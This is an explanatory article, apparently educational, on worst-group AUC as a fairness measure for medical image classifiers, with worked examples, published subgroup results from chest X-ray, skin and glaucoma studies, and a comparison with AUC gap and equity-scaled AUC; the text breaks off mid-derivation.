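# Worst-Group AUC as a Fairness Metric for Medical Image Classifiers

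## Diagnostic classifiers, AUC and patient groups

AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the usual measure of how well a medical image classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Worst-group AUC is the AUC in the patient group where it is lowest. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.805 over all test patients but 0.648 among those aged 40 or younger.

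Those patients were the smallest of the study's three age groups, and Franco and colleagues calculated no confidence intervals, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. But someone who saw only the first figure would have had no reason to look for a shortfall.

### From image to score

A digital X-ray or photograph is a grid of pixel values. An image classifier is a program that takes in this grid and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the disease is more likely to be present.

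Many classifiers work in two stages. A large neural network, the encoder, converts the image into several hundred numbers that describe its shapes and textures, and a much smaller model combines those numbers into the score. In the pleural effusion study, the encoder was ResNet-18, a standard network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) paired 13 different encoders with logistic regression, one of the simplest second stages, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

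Calculating an AUC requires one score per case, so when a model returns several scores per scan, researchers have to reduce them to one. Sybil, a lung cancer model, takes a whole chest CT scan and gives a risk for each of the next six years. Venkadesh21 scores each nodule that a human reader has marked, using only a small block of tissue around it. To compare the two, *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) used Sybil's first-year risk and Venkadesh21's highest nodule score in each scan.

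Developers train a model by feeding it images with known answers and adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of fairness methods for medical imaging (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), defines standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), as minimising the average error over all images while ignoring patient attributes such as sex and age. A group that supplies 3% of the training images therefore gets about 3% of the weighting in that average.

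### From score to call

Before a doctor can act on a score, someone has to pick a threshold. Images that score above it count as positive and the rest as negative. One international lung screening trial, for example, uses a threshold of 6% on the Brock model, a risk calculator for lung nodules. Under the protocol Gaur and colleagues describe, participants at or above 6% should have another CT scan after three months, while those below it wait a year or two.

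Once a threshold is set, the model can make two kinds of error, which are measured separately. Sensitivity is the share of images with the disease that the model calls positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the disease that the model calls positive. Specificity is the share of images without the disease that the model calls negative, so it equals 1 minus the FPR. Prevalence is the share of all images that show the disease, so it depends on the patients and not on the model. It can vary a lot between groups. In the data that Franco and colleagues used, 28.5% of images from the youngest group showed pleural effusion, compared with 45.6% from the oldest.

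Suppose a model gives three diseased images scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy images scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Prevalence is 3/7, or 43%. At a threshold of 0.6, the model classifies two of the three diseased images as positive (sensitivity 2/3) and one of the four healthy images as positive (FPR 1/4, specificity 3/4). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises sensitivity to 3/3, but it also raises the FPR to 2/4 because the healthy image with a score of 0.5 is now classified as positive.

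Weighing false positives against false negatives is a medical judgement. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Because they disagree so much, a summary of the model's performance that does not depend on the threshold is useful.

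### The ROC curve and its area

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve provides one. It plots sensitivity against FPR at every possible threshold. For the seven images, moving the threshold down past one score at a time gives these points:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.45 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 2/4 |
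| 0.20 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

With FPR on the horizontal axis, the curve is a staircase. The area under it consists of four columns, each 1/4 wide, with heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The AUC is their total area, 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

An easier way to get the same number is to pair every diseased image with every healthy one and find the fraction of pairs in which the diseased image has the higher score. The diseased image at 0.9 outranks all four healthy images, the one at 0.7 outranks three (all but the one at 0.8), and the one at 0.4 outranks two. That makes 9 correct pairs out of 12, or 0.75 again. The two methods agree because each healthy image accounts for one column under the curve, and the height of the column is the share of diseased images that outrank it.

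In general, for $m$ diseased images with scores $s_i$ and $n$ healthy images with scores $t_j$,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not. AUC is therefore the chance that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it, with ties counting half. If the healthy image at 0.8 had scored 0.7 instead, it would have tied with a diseased image, and the AUC would have been 9.5/12, or 0.79. (Some papers write AUROC for the same quantity, and statisticians also call it the c statistic.)

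Because the AUC comes from the pair count, it depends only on the order of the scores. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. So a high AUC does not show that the scores work at a particular threshold. Van Calster and colleagues add that there is no AUC above which a model should be called "useful".

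The other property is that prevalence alone does not change the AUC. Replacing each of the four healthy images with ten copies lowers the prevalence from 43% to 7%, but 90 of the 120 pairs are correct, so the AUC is still 0.75. This makes the AUC convenient for comparing patient groups with different prevalence. Such comparisons assume, however, that the cases in each group are equally hard to classify. A group whose disease is mostly advanced and obvious tends to have a higher AUC than one with many early cases, whatever its prevalence.

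Chest X-ray models often detect a dozen or more findings at once, each with its own AUC. Researchers commonly publish the plain average of these AUCs, called the macro AUC, as in *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a chest X-ray model.

### Why accuracy is a poor summary

Accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is easier to explain than AUC, but it can be badly misleading when a disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 people have the disease, a prevalence of 5%, a model that calls everyone healthy is right about 950 people and so is 95% accurate, but it misses all 50 who have it. The AUC reveals this failure. Because the model gives everyone the same score, all 47,500 pairs of a sick and a healthy person are ties, and the AUC is 0.5.

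Less extreme models can have this problem too. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy an "improper" measure at most thresholds a clinic would choose, because a model with the wrong probabilities can score higher than a model with the right ones.

Some researchers similarly complain that AUC doesn't show what share of a model's positive calls are wrong. Among the same 1,000 people, even a model with a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 10% produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of its positive calls are wrong. These critics often prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account the share of positive calls that are correct. Van Calster and colleagues reject the argument. They hold that AUC measures how well the scores separate people with and without the disease, and that how rare the disease is and how much harm each error does need separate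 measures.

Their position seems clearly right for comparing patient groups. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on prevalence, so it would typically differ between a group with 28.5% prevalence and one with 45.6%, even if the model separated sick from healthy patients equally well in both. They also agree that AUC is not enough on its own, and recommend reporting it with a check of whether predicted probabilities match observed rates and a measure of clinical benefit.

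### What counts as a patient group

A patient group is a set of patients who share a value of a recorded attribute, such as women or people under 40. Researchers usually group patients by one attribute at a time. They depend on what a hospital or trial recorded, and some attributes are recorded more reliably than others.

Sex is normally the male or female entry in the patient's record. Age is also easy to obtain, but researchers have to divide it into bands, and they choose different cutoffs, so the "oldest group" covers different ages in different studies. Franco and colleagues used three bands, with cutoffs at 40 and 60. Lotfinia and colleagues used four, with the oldest starting at 80, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses three, with the oldest starting at 65.

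Race is harder to assign. In one large hospital dataset, a patient's recorded race can differ between admissions, so Lotfinia and colleagues used the most frequent entry. In the US lung screening trial used to develop Sybil, participants reported their own race on a questionnaire. Gaur and colleagues caution that racial categories are imprecise and depend on the society the data come from. The groups can also differ greatly in size. Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray test data included 10,972 White patients and 552 Hispanic or Latino patients.

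For skin images, the usual attribute is skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The scale began as a way to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, and *CIRCLe* (2022), a paper on skin classifiers, cautions that it does not represent all skin types. Because few datasets have enough images of each type, researchers generally merge the six into three bands: I–II, III–IV and V–VI.

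Assigning a skin type from a photograph is imprecise. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, an AI system and a dermatologist chose the same type for only 45.7% of 129 images, although they were within one type of each other for 90.7%. Grouping the types into three bands raised exact agreement to 67.4%, but the AI system and the dermatologist still put about a third of the images in different groups.

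### The public datasets

Much of the research on AUC in patient groups draws on the same few public datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Contents | Recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 222,793 | Chest X-rays | Sex, age, race, insurance |
| MIMIC-CXR | 370,955 | Chest X-rays | Sex, age, race, insurance |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | Chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health | Sex, age |
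| HAM10000 | 9,948 | Magnified images of skin lesions | Sex, age |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 | Photographs of 114 skin conditions | Skin type |
| DDI (Diverse Dermatology Images) | 656 | Photographs of skin lesions | Skin type, in three bands |

The counts for CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and HAM10000 cover only the images that Zong and colleagues kept after dropping those with no recorded attributes. Other researchers filter differently (Lotfinia and colleagues used 157,865 CheXpert images), so two results on CheXpert may come from rather different sets of patients. Zong and colleagues also cite earlier work that found far more disease-label errors in some CheXpert groups than in others. Such errors can distort a group's AUC even if the model treats everyone alike.

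Fitzpatrick17k is a large but noisy skin-type dataset. Its images come from two online atlases, and two to five annotators, who were not dermatologists, labeled the skin type in each. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) estimates that these labels have an error rate of 3.4% relative to dermatologists. That estimate looks optimistic given a later audit, which found inconsistent skin-type labels and so many near-duplicate images that removing them left 11,394 of the 16,577, according to *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026). Most of the images also show light skin. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) used only images of benign or malignant growths with a known skin type, and 135 of those 1,746 images showed types V and VI.

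DDI has much better labels. Pathologists confirmed every diagnosis (*Disparities in Dermatology AI*, 2021), and two dermatologists checked the skin types. The three skin-type bands are also close in size, with 208, 241 and 207 images (*SkinCon*, 2023). But DDI is small. Franco and colleagues set aside a fifth of it for testing, so their test set has about 40 images of types V and VI. Since 23% of the images in that band are malignant, roughly ten of the 40 would be, and the group's AUC depends on how those few images rank against the benign ones.

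## How worst-group AUC is defined and calculated

A subgroup AUC, written $\mathrm{AUC}_g$ for a group $g$, is an ordinary AUC calculated only from that group's images. Worst-group AUC is the lowest of these values over the list of groups $G$:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g \in G} \mathrm{AUC}_g.$$

A worst-group AUC of 0.75 means that in every evaluated group, the classifier scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy image from the same group at least 75% of the time, with ties counting half. It does not measure performance in other groups.

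Zong and colleagues base worst-group AUC on max-min fairness, the view that the fairer of two models is the one that does better for its worst-served group. They use AUC to measure how well a model serves each group, and the lowest of these values is the model's worst-group AUC.

The evaluator needs to know which group each patient belongs to, but the model does not. For example, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, never give their system demographic data during testing and use it only to calculate fairness metrics.

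### The procedure

1. Choose the attributes and the group boundaries before looking at any results. Someone who tries many age cut-offs and keeps the most alarming one will find a low AUC partly by chance.
2. Run the model on held-out patients, meaning people who supplied no images for training.
3. Count the diseased and the healthy images in each group, and drop any group that has too few of either.
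4. Calculate the AUC of each remaining group.
5. Take the lowest.
6. Name the group it came from, and list the groups that were too small to include.
7. Attach a confidence interval, for instance by resampling the test patients many times and finding the minimum afresh each time, since a different group may come last.

The second step takes some care because one patient often has several images. Zong and colleagues kept all of a patient's CheXpert images in the same part of the data, and did the same with a glaucoma dataset that has photographs of both eyes. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, avoided the problem by using only one eye per person, from the last visit. Their dataset has 3,300 people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients.

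### A worked example

Franco and colleagues tested five classifiers on DDI, the skin lesion dataset with pathologist-confirmed diagnoses. PanDerm is a large model built for dermatology. The SVM (support vector machine) and the MLP (a small neural network) are conventional classifiers, and the two quantum models do part of their calculation on a simulated quantum computer. These are the AUCs before any attempt to make the models fairer:

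| Model | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI | Pooled AUC | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanDerm | 0.858 | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.759 |
| SVM | 0.847 | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.751 |
| MLP | 0.854 | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.718 |
| Quantum SVM | 0.858 | 0.671 | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.671 |
| Quantum CNN | 0.840 | 0.722 | 0.681 | 0.737 | 0.681 |

For the quantum SVM, the calculation is min(0.858, 0.671, 0.900) = 0.671. Stated in full, the result is "0.671, for skin types III–IV, out of three bands". This model has the second-highest pooled AUC in the table but the lowest worst-group AUC. The gap between it and the quantum CNN is too small to mean much, because each band has only about 10 to 15 malignant images in a test set.

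Identifying the worst group matters because it can differ between models. Types III–IV have the lowest AUC for four of the classifiers, and types V–VI for the quantum CNN. On chest X-rays, the same study found that EVA-X, a large chest X-ray model, did worst on patients over 60 (0.907), while the other four classifiers did worst on patients aged 40 or younger (0.524 to 0.648). A developer collecting more training images would need to look for different patients in each case.

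### How group boundaries move the result

Researchers group the same patients in different ways. *Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) splits CheXpert patients into two groups at age 60, while Zong and colleagues' statistics for the same dataset list five 20-year age groups.

This choice can matter more than the choice of model. Franco and colleagues' SVM had an AUC of 0.531 for patients aged 40 or younger, 0.840 for those aged 41 to 60 and 0.791 for those over 60, so its worst-group AUC was 0.531. Suppose they had cut only at 60, which would have merged the two younger bands. Going by Zong and colleagues' age shares and Franco and colleagues' prevalences, about 11% of the pairs in the merged group would come entirely from the youngest band and 44% entirely from the 41–60 band. The other 45% would match a diseased image from one band with a healthy image from the other.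 If the model ranked 80% of those correctly (an assumption, since nobody has published the figure), the merged group's AUC would be

$$0.11 \times 0.531 + 0.44 \times 0.840 + 0.45 \times 0.80 \approx 0.79.$$

The worst-group AUC would rise from 0.53 to 0.79 with no change to the model.

Splitting patients into finer groups usually lowers the worst-group AUC, but not always. A merged group can have a lower AUC than either of its parts if the model does badly enough at ranking pairs in which the positive case comes from one part and the negative case from the other.

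Skin type raises the same issue. Masroor and colleagues use two groups, one for types coded 0 to 2 and one for all higher codes. A two-way split removes the middle band, which is usually the weakest in the DDI results above. Splitting types I–II from the rest would merge the quantum SVM's weakest band (0.671) with its strongest (0.900).

A two-way split by race can be just as unhelpful. Zong et al. and Masroor et al. both compare White with non-White patients. On Luo et al.'s glaucoma data, the baseline model had an average AUC of 0.880 for Asian patients, 0.863 for White patients and 0.795 for Black patients. A non-White group would have combined Asian and Black patients, the groups with the highest and lowest AUCs.

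Using the finest available groups can leave very few test images in some of them. Zong and colleagues hold out a tenth of Fitzpatrick17k for testing, which by their statistics leaves about 64 images of type VI, roughly six of them malignant. Merging types V and VI gives about 23 malignant images. Three bands therefore seem a reasonable compromise for a dataset of this size, although they may still hide a problem specific to type VI.

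### When a group is too small

A group's AUC is undefined when a sample contains no diseased images from that group, because there are no pairs to compare and the formula divides by zero. HAM10000 contains about 240 images from patients under 20, and by Zong and colleagues' figures only one of them is malignant. A random tenth of the dataset has a 90% chance of missing that image.

Groups with only a few pairs are more misleading, because their AUC looks as reliable as any other. Luo and colleagues also compared nine training methods by marital status. Legally separated patients made up 1.2% of their data, or about 11 of the 900 people in the test set. The AUC for this group ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 depending on the method, while the pooled AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. This group had the lowest AUC for eight of the nine methods, so the worst-group AUC for those eight was based on about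 11 people.

The published values suggest that they were calculated from very little data. Four of the nine are 0.5556, 0.6296, 0.7778 and 0.8519, which are 15/27, 17/27, 21/27 and 23/27. These values fit a group with only 27 pairs, such as three people with one diagnosis and nine with the other. Luo and colleagues present the group's rise from 0.63 at baseline to 0.85 under their own method as a success, but if the count of 27 is right, the improvement amounts to six pairs.

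An eligibility rule prevents this kind of result. It should set separate minimums for diseased and healthy images, because the scarcer class limits how precisely AUC can be estimated. One diseased image and 100 healthy ones make 100 pairs, but all depend on the score of the one diseased image. A group can also have many images in total but few in one class. In CheXpert, a tenth of the dataset would include about 2,900 images from patients aged 80 or over, but only around 110 of those would be free of any finding.

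Setting the minimum is a judgement call. With ten diseased images, each one accounts for a tenth of the group's AUC, which seems too much for a main result. Evaluators should fix the minimum in advance and publish which groups they dropped. Otherwise, readers could assume that the worst-group AUC covers patients whom nobody was able to assess.

### One attribute or several

Zong and colleagues calculate worst-group AUC for one attribute at a time, so each dataset has several values. For standard training on CheXpert, they report 0.881 by sex, 0.878 by race and 0.784 by age. They tuned a separate model for each attribute, so these figures are not for exactly the same model. Someone who checked only sex and race would have concluded that the model worked about equally well for everyone.

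To get one number, an evaluator can put all the groups on a single list and take the lowest AUC, which here is 0.784. These groups overlap because every patient has a sex, an age and a race, but the definition allows that. A longer list makes a low value more likely to occur by chance. The list also leaves out combinations such as older women unless the evaluator adds them as separate groups.

### Models that detect many findings

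A chest X-ray model that predicts a dozen findings has a dozen AUCs in each group. Evaluators can average the AUCs within each group and take the lowest average, or take the lowest group AUC for each finding and average those. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose a model detects pleural effusion and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Its AUC for effusion is 0.90 in men and 0.80 in women, and its AUC for pneumothorax is 0.80 in men and 0.90 in women. Averaging over the two findings first gives 0.85 for each sex, so the worst-group AUC is 0.85 and the sexes look equal. Taking the lower AUC for each finding first gives 0.80 for effusion (the AUC for women) and 0.80 for pneumothorax (the AUC for men), which average to 0.80.

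With $K$ findings, the average of the minima can never be the higher of the two:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min_{g}\mathrm{AUC}_{g,k} \;\le\; \min_{g}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{AUC}_{g,k}.$$

For each finding, the lowest group AUC is no higher than any group's AUC. The average of these minima over findings is therefore no higher than any group's average AUC, including the lowest.

The minimum for each finding is usually more useful, because a model's accuracy on pneumothorax doesn't help a patient with an effusion. A paper that has room for only one number should at least state whether it averaged across findings before or after taking the minimum across groups. The eligibility rule also has to apply to each finding separately, since a group may have hundreds of effusions but only three hernias. If an evaluator then drops hernia for that group alone, the averages being compared will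 cover different sets of diseases.

Zong and colleagues avoid the problem by using a single CheXpert label, "No Finding", which separates X-rays with any abnormality from those with none. This makes hundreds of comparisons manageable. But a model could detect abnormalities equally well in both sexes and still be much worse at identifying a particular disease in one of them.

### Repeated training runs

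Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so researchers usually train a model several times and average the results. Zong and colleagues use three runs, and Luo and colleagues use five. Here too, the result depends on whether researchers average before or after taking the minimum across groups.

| | Men | Women | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
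| Run 2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Run 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.843 |

In this invented example, the minimum of the means is 0.85 and the mean of the minima is 0.843. The mean of the minima is lower because the worst group changes in run 2. If the same group had the lowest AUC in every run, the two values would be equal.

Luo and colleagues' baseline model shows both situations. By race, the mean AUC was 0.795 for Black patients and 0.863 for the next-lowest group, with standard deviations across runs of less than 0.01, so Black patients almost certainly had the lowest AUC in every run. By sex, the mean was 0.849 for men and 0.854 for women, with standard deviations of 0.009 and 0.008, so the order probably changed between runs. If the AUCs for men and women varied independently and were normally distributed, the lower AUC in each run would average about 0.846, slightly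 below the men's mean of 0.849.

The mean of the minima estimates how well a single trained model, such as one a hospital installs, will perform on its worst group. The minimum of the means is better for identifying a group on which a training method consistently performs poorly.

Neither the averages nor the spread between runs can replace a confidence interval. Franco and colleagues drew a new training and test split for each of their five runs, and they warn that their standard deviations show how stable a result is across repetitions and are not confidence intervals for the AUC.

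### AUC gap and standard deviation

Papers that report worst-group AUC often report other summaries of the same subgroup AUCs. The commonest is the AUC gap, the highest subgroup AUC minus the lowest:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \max_{g \in G}\mathrm{AUC}_g - \min_{g \in G}\mathrm{AUC}_g.$$

For PanDerm on DDI, this is 0.858 − 0.759 = 0.099. A smaller gap means more equal AUCs, but the subtraction removes all information about how high they are. Zong and colleagues' results by race on MIMIC-CXR include two models with exactly the same gap:

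| Training method | Pooled AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.8607 | 0.8531 | 0.0088 |
| SWAD | 0.8710 | 0.8638 | 0.0088 |
| SAM | 0.8306 | 0.8254 | 0.0012 |

Resampling makes each group appear equally often during training. SWAD averages the model's weights over many points in training, and SAM favors weights that still work well after small changes. Resampling and SWAD are tied on the gap, but SWAD's worst-group AUC is about 0.01 higher. SAM has the smallest gap of the eleven methods compared and also the lowest worst-group AUC.

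The gap also ignores every group between the two extremes. The standard deviation of the subgroup AUCs takes them into account:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\left(\mathrm{AUC}_g - \overline{\mathrm{AUC}}\right)^2},$$

where $|G|$ is the number of groups and $\overline{\mathrm{AUC}}$ is the plain average of their AUCs. PanDerm's average is 0.809, its three deviations are 0.049, −0.050 and 0.002, and the standard deviation is 0.040. Some software divides by $|G| - 1$ instead, which gives 0.050, a large difference for so few groups. Like the gap, the standard deviation stays the same if every group's AUC falls by the same amount.

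### Equity-scaled AUC

Luo and colleagues wanted a measure that would not reward a model for being equally bad for everyone. Their equity-scaled AUC starts from the pooled AUC and reduces it according to how far the subgroup AUCs are from it:

$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1 + \sum_{g \in G}\left|\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_g\right|}.$$

If every subgroup AUC equals the pooled AUC, the sum is zero and the score is the pooled AUC. For PanDerm, the subgroup AUCs differ from the pooled AUC of 0.814 by 0.044, 0.055 and 0.003. These differences sum to 0.102, so the equity-scaled AUC is 0.814/1.102 = 0.739. The AUCs have to be on a scale from 0 to 1, because percentages would make the denominator far too large.

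These are all four measures for the DDI classifiers:

| Model | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Standard deviation | Equity-scaled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanDerm | 0.759 | 0.099 | 0.040 | 0.739 |
| SVM | 0.751 | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.692 |
| MLP | 0.718 | 0.136 | 0.056 | 0.677 |
| Quantum CNN | 0.681 | 0.159 | 0.067 | 0.628 |
| Quantum SVM | 0.671 | 0.229 | 0.100 | 0.613 |

Worst-group AUC and equity-scaled AUC rank the models the same way here. The gap and the standard deviation rank the top two in opposite orders. The SVM has a slightly smaller gap than PanDerm but a larger standard deviation, because two of its bands are far below the third.

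Papers define equity-scaled AUC differently. *FairEnc* (2026), which presents a glaucoma model, uses the original formula, while *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark of large medical imaging models, divides by 1 plus the standard deviation of the subgroup AUCs. Under the second definition, PanDerm scores 0.782 and the SVM 0.738. PanDerm scores 0.739 under the original formula, so a reader who compared that with the SVM's 0.738 from another paper could conclude that the two models were equally good.

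*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) prints the original formula with a minus sign in the denominator. This is probably a misprint, since larger gaps between groups would then raise a model's score. The quantum SVM would get 0.793/(1 − 0.294) = 1.12, which is impossible for an AUC. Papers that use the measure should print the formula they used.

Even in its original form, the measure has weaknesses that worst-group AUC does not share. Its penalty is a sum, so it tends to grow with the number of groups. For their baseline model, Luo and colleagues report 0.838 with two sexes, 0.774 with three racial groups and 0.629 with five marital statuses, although the pooled AUC was about 0.85 each time. (Small groups are a problem for this measure too. The legally separated patients account for almost two thirds of the last penalty.)

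It can also fall when patients are better off. Two of the methods that Luo and colleagues tested by race had nearly identical AUCs for Black patients, the worst-served group:

| Method | Asian | Black | White | Equity-scaled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable batch normalisation | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.858 | 0.798 |
| FSCL+ with identity normalisation | 0.884 | 0.812 | 0.890 | 0.787 |

Both methods rescale the numbers the network extracts from an image. The first rescales them the same way for everyone, and the second rescales them separately for each group, after a training stage designed to reduce bias. The second has a higher AUC for Asian and White patients and the same AUC, to three decimal places, for Black patients. The two methods tie on worst-group AUC, but the second has a lower equity-scaled AUC because that formula penalizes any group AUC that differs from the pooled AUC, even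 one that is higher.

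## How a pooled AUC can hide a weak group

A pooled AUC is calculated from every pair of a diseased and a healthy image in the test set. Some pairs come from a single patient group, while others compare a diseased image from one group with a healthy image from another. Subgroup AUCs leave out these cross-group pairs, so a model's pooled AUC can be very different from its subgroup AUCs.

### Splitting the pairs by group

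Take the seven images used earlier to calculate an AUC of 0.75, and suppose that those scoring 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 show men and the other three show women. The table gives the number of pairs that the model ranks correctly:

| | Healthy men (0.5, 0.3) | Healthy women (0.8, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased men (0.9, 0.7) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Diseased woman (0.4) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The pooled AUC is still 9/12, but the AUC is 1 for men and 0.5 for women. Only two of the 12 pairs compare two women, and six compare a man with a woman.

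The same count works for any number of groups. A test set with $m$ diseased and $n$ healthy images has $mn$ pairs. If $m_g$ of the diseased images come from group $g$ and $n_h$ of the healthy images come from group $h$, then $m_g n_h$ pairs match one with the other. Let $p_g = m_g/m$ be group $g$'s share of the diseased images and $q_h = n_h/n$ be group $h$'s share of the healthy ones. These pairs are then a fraction $p_g q_h$ of the total. Let $\mathrm{AUC}(g,h)$ be the chance that a random diseased image from $g$ scores higher than a random healthy image from $h$, with ties counting half. Adding up all the combinations gives

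$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h} p_g\, q_h\, \mathrm{AUC}(g,h).$$

When $g$ and $h$ are the same group, $\mathrm{AUC}(g,g)$ is that group's subgroup AUC. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proves this decomposition for all risk scores, not only those from images.

A group with 10% of the patients and average prevalence has 10% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones. Both images come from the group in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of diseased-healthy pairs, and exactly one does in another 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The remaining 81% don't involve the group. If the group's own AUC fell from 1 to 0 and the rankings within all other pairs stayed the same, the pooled AUC would fall by 0.01.

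A smaller group's AUC has almost no effect on the pooled AUC, because the group's share of the pairs shrinks with the square of its size. Legally separated patients make up 1.2% of Luo and colleagues' glaucoma data. If glaucoma were as common among them as in the whole dataset, they would supply about 0.014% of the pairs, so even the wide swings in their AUC could hardly change the pooled AUC.

### A small group with a low AUC

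A model that ranks images poorly within a group usually also misranks some pairs of images from that group and another. How many it misranks depends on how the group's scores compare with those of other groups.

Suppose the scores of diseased and healthy images each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that the centres of the two curves are a distance $d$ apart. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

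$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The formula also works for cross-group pairs, with $d$ as the distance from one group's healthy curve to the other group's diseased curve.

Suppose 90% of patients belong to a majority group with $d = 1.81$, which gives an AUC of 0.90, and the other 10% belong to a minority group with $d = 0.36$, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Both groups have the same prevalence, and their pairs of curves have the same midpoint. The diseased and healthy curves are therefore centred 0.91 above and below the midpoint for the majority, and 0.18 above and below it for the minority. When a diseased image from one group is paired with a healthy image from the other, the centres of their curves are 0.91 + 0.18 = 1.09 apart, whichever group the diseased image comes from. The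 AUC for these cross-group pairs is therefore 0.78.

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | AUC | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both images from the majority | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.729 |
| One image from each group | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.140 |
| Both images from the minority | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| All pairs | 1.00 | | 0.875 |

The pooled AUC is about 0.875, only 0.025 lower than if the model worked equally well for everyone. Nearly all of that drop (0.022) comes from the cross-group pairs. Even if the model were guessing in the minority group, with both of that group's curves at the midpoint, the pooled AUC would still be 0.867. A reader who sees 0.875 cannot tell that 0.90 was possible.

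Changing only the size of the minority group gives these results:

| Minority's share of patients | Pairs within the minority | Cross-group pairs | Pooled AUC | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 2% | 0.898 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.888 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 0.875 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 0.849 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.764 | 0.60 |

A low AUC is thus hardest to detect in the smallest groups, whose own AUCs are also the least precise. Even when the weak group includes half of all patients, the pooled AUC is 0.16 higher than that group's own AUC.

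### Two groups with equal AUCs

Cross-group pairs can also raise the pooled AUC above the AUC of every group. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.70 ($d = 0.74$) among both older and younger patients. The older group has 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones, and its scores are two standard deviations higher for both kinds of image.

| Diseased image | Healthy image | Share of all pairs | Distance between centres | AUC |
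|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Younger | 0.81 | 2.74 | 0.97 |
| Older | Older | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Younger | Younger | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Younger | Older | 0.01 | −1.26 | 0.19 |

The pooled AUC is about 0.92, but the worst-group AUC is 0.70. Because the AUC gap is zero, anyone who looked only at the pooled AUC and the gap would see a model with a high AUC and no inequality. The model mostly separates old patients from young ones, which is enough to rank most pairs correctly because most diseased patients are old and most healthy ones are young.

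It helps to ask how well a score would do if it depended only on the patient's group. Let the older group have a share $p$ of the diseased images and $q$ of the healthy ones, and give every older patient a 1 and every younger patient a 0. Pairs from within a group are ties and count half, so the AUC works out as

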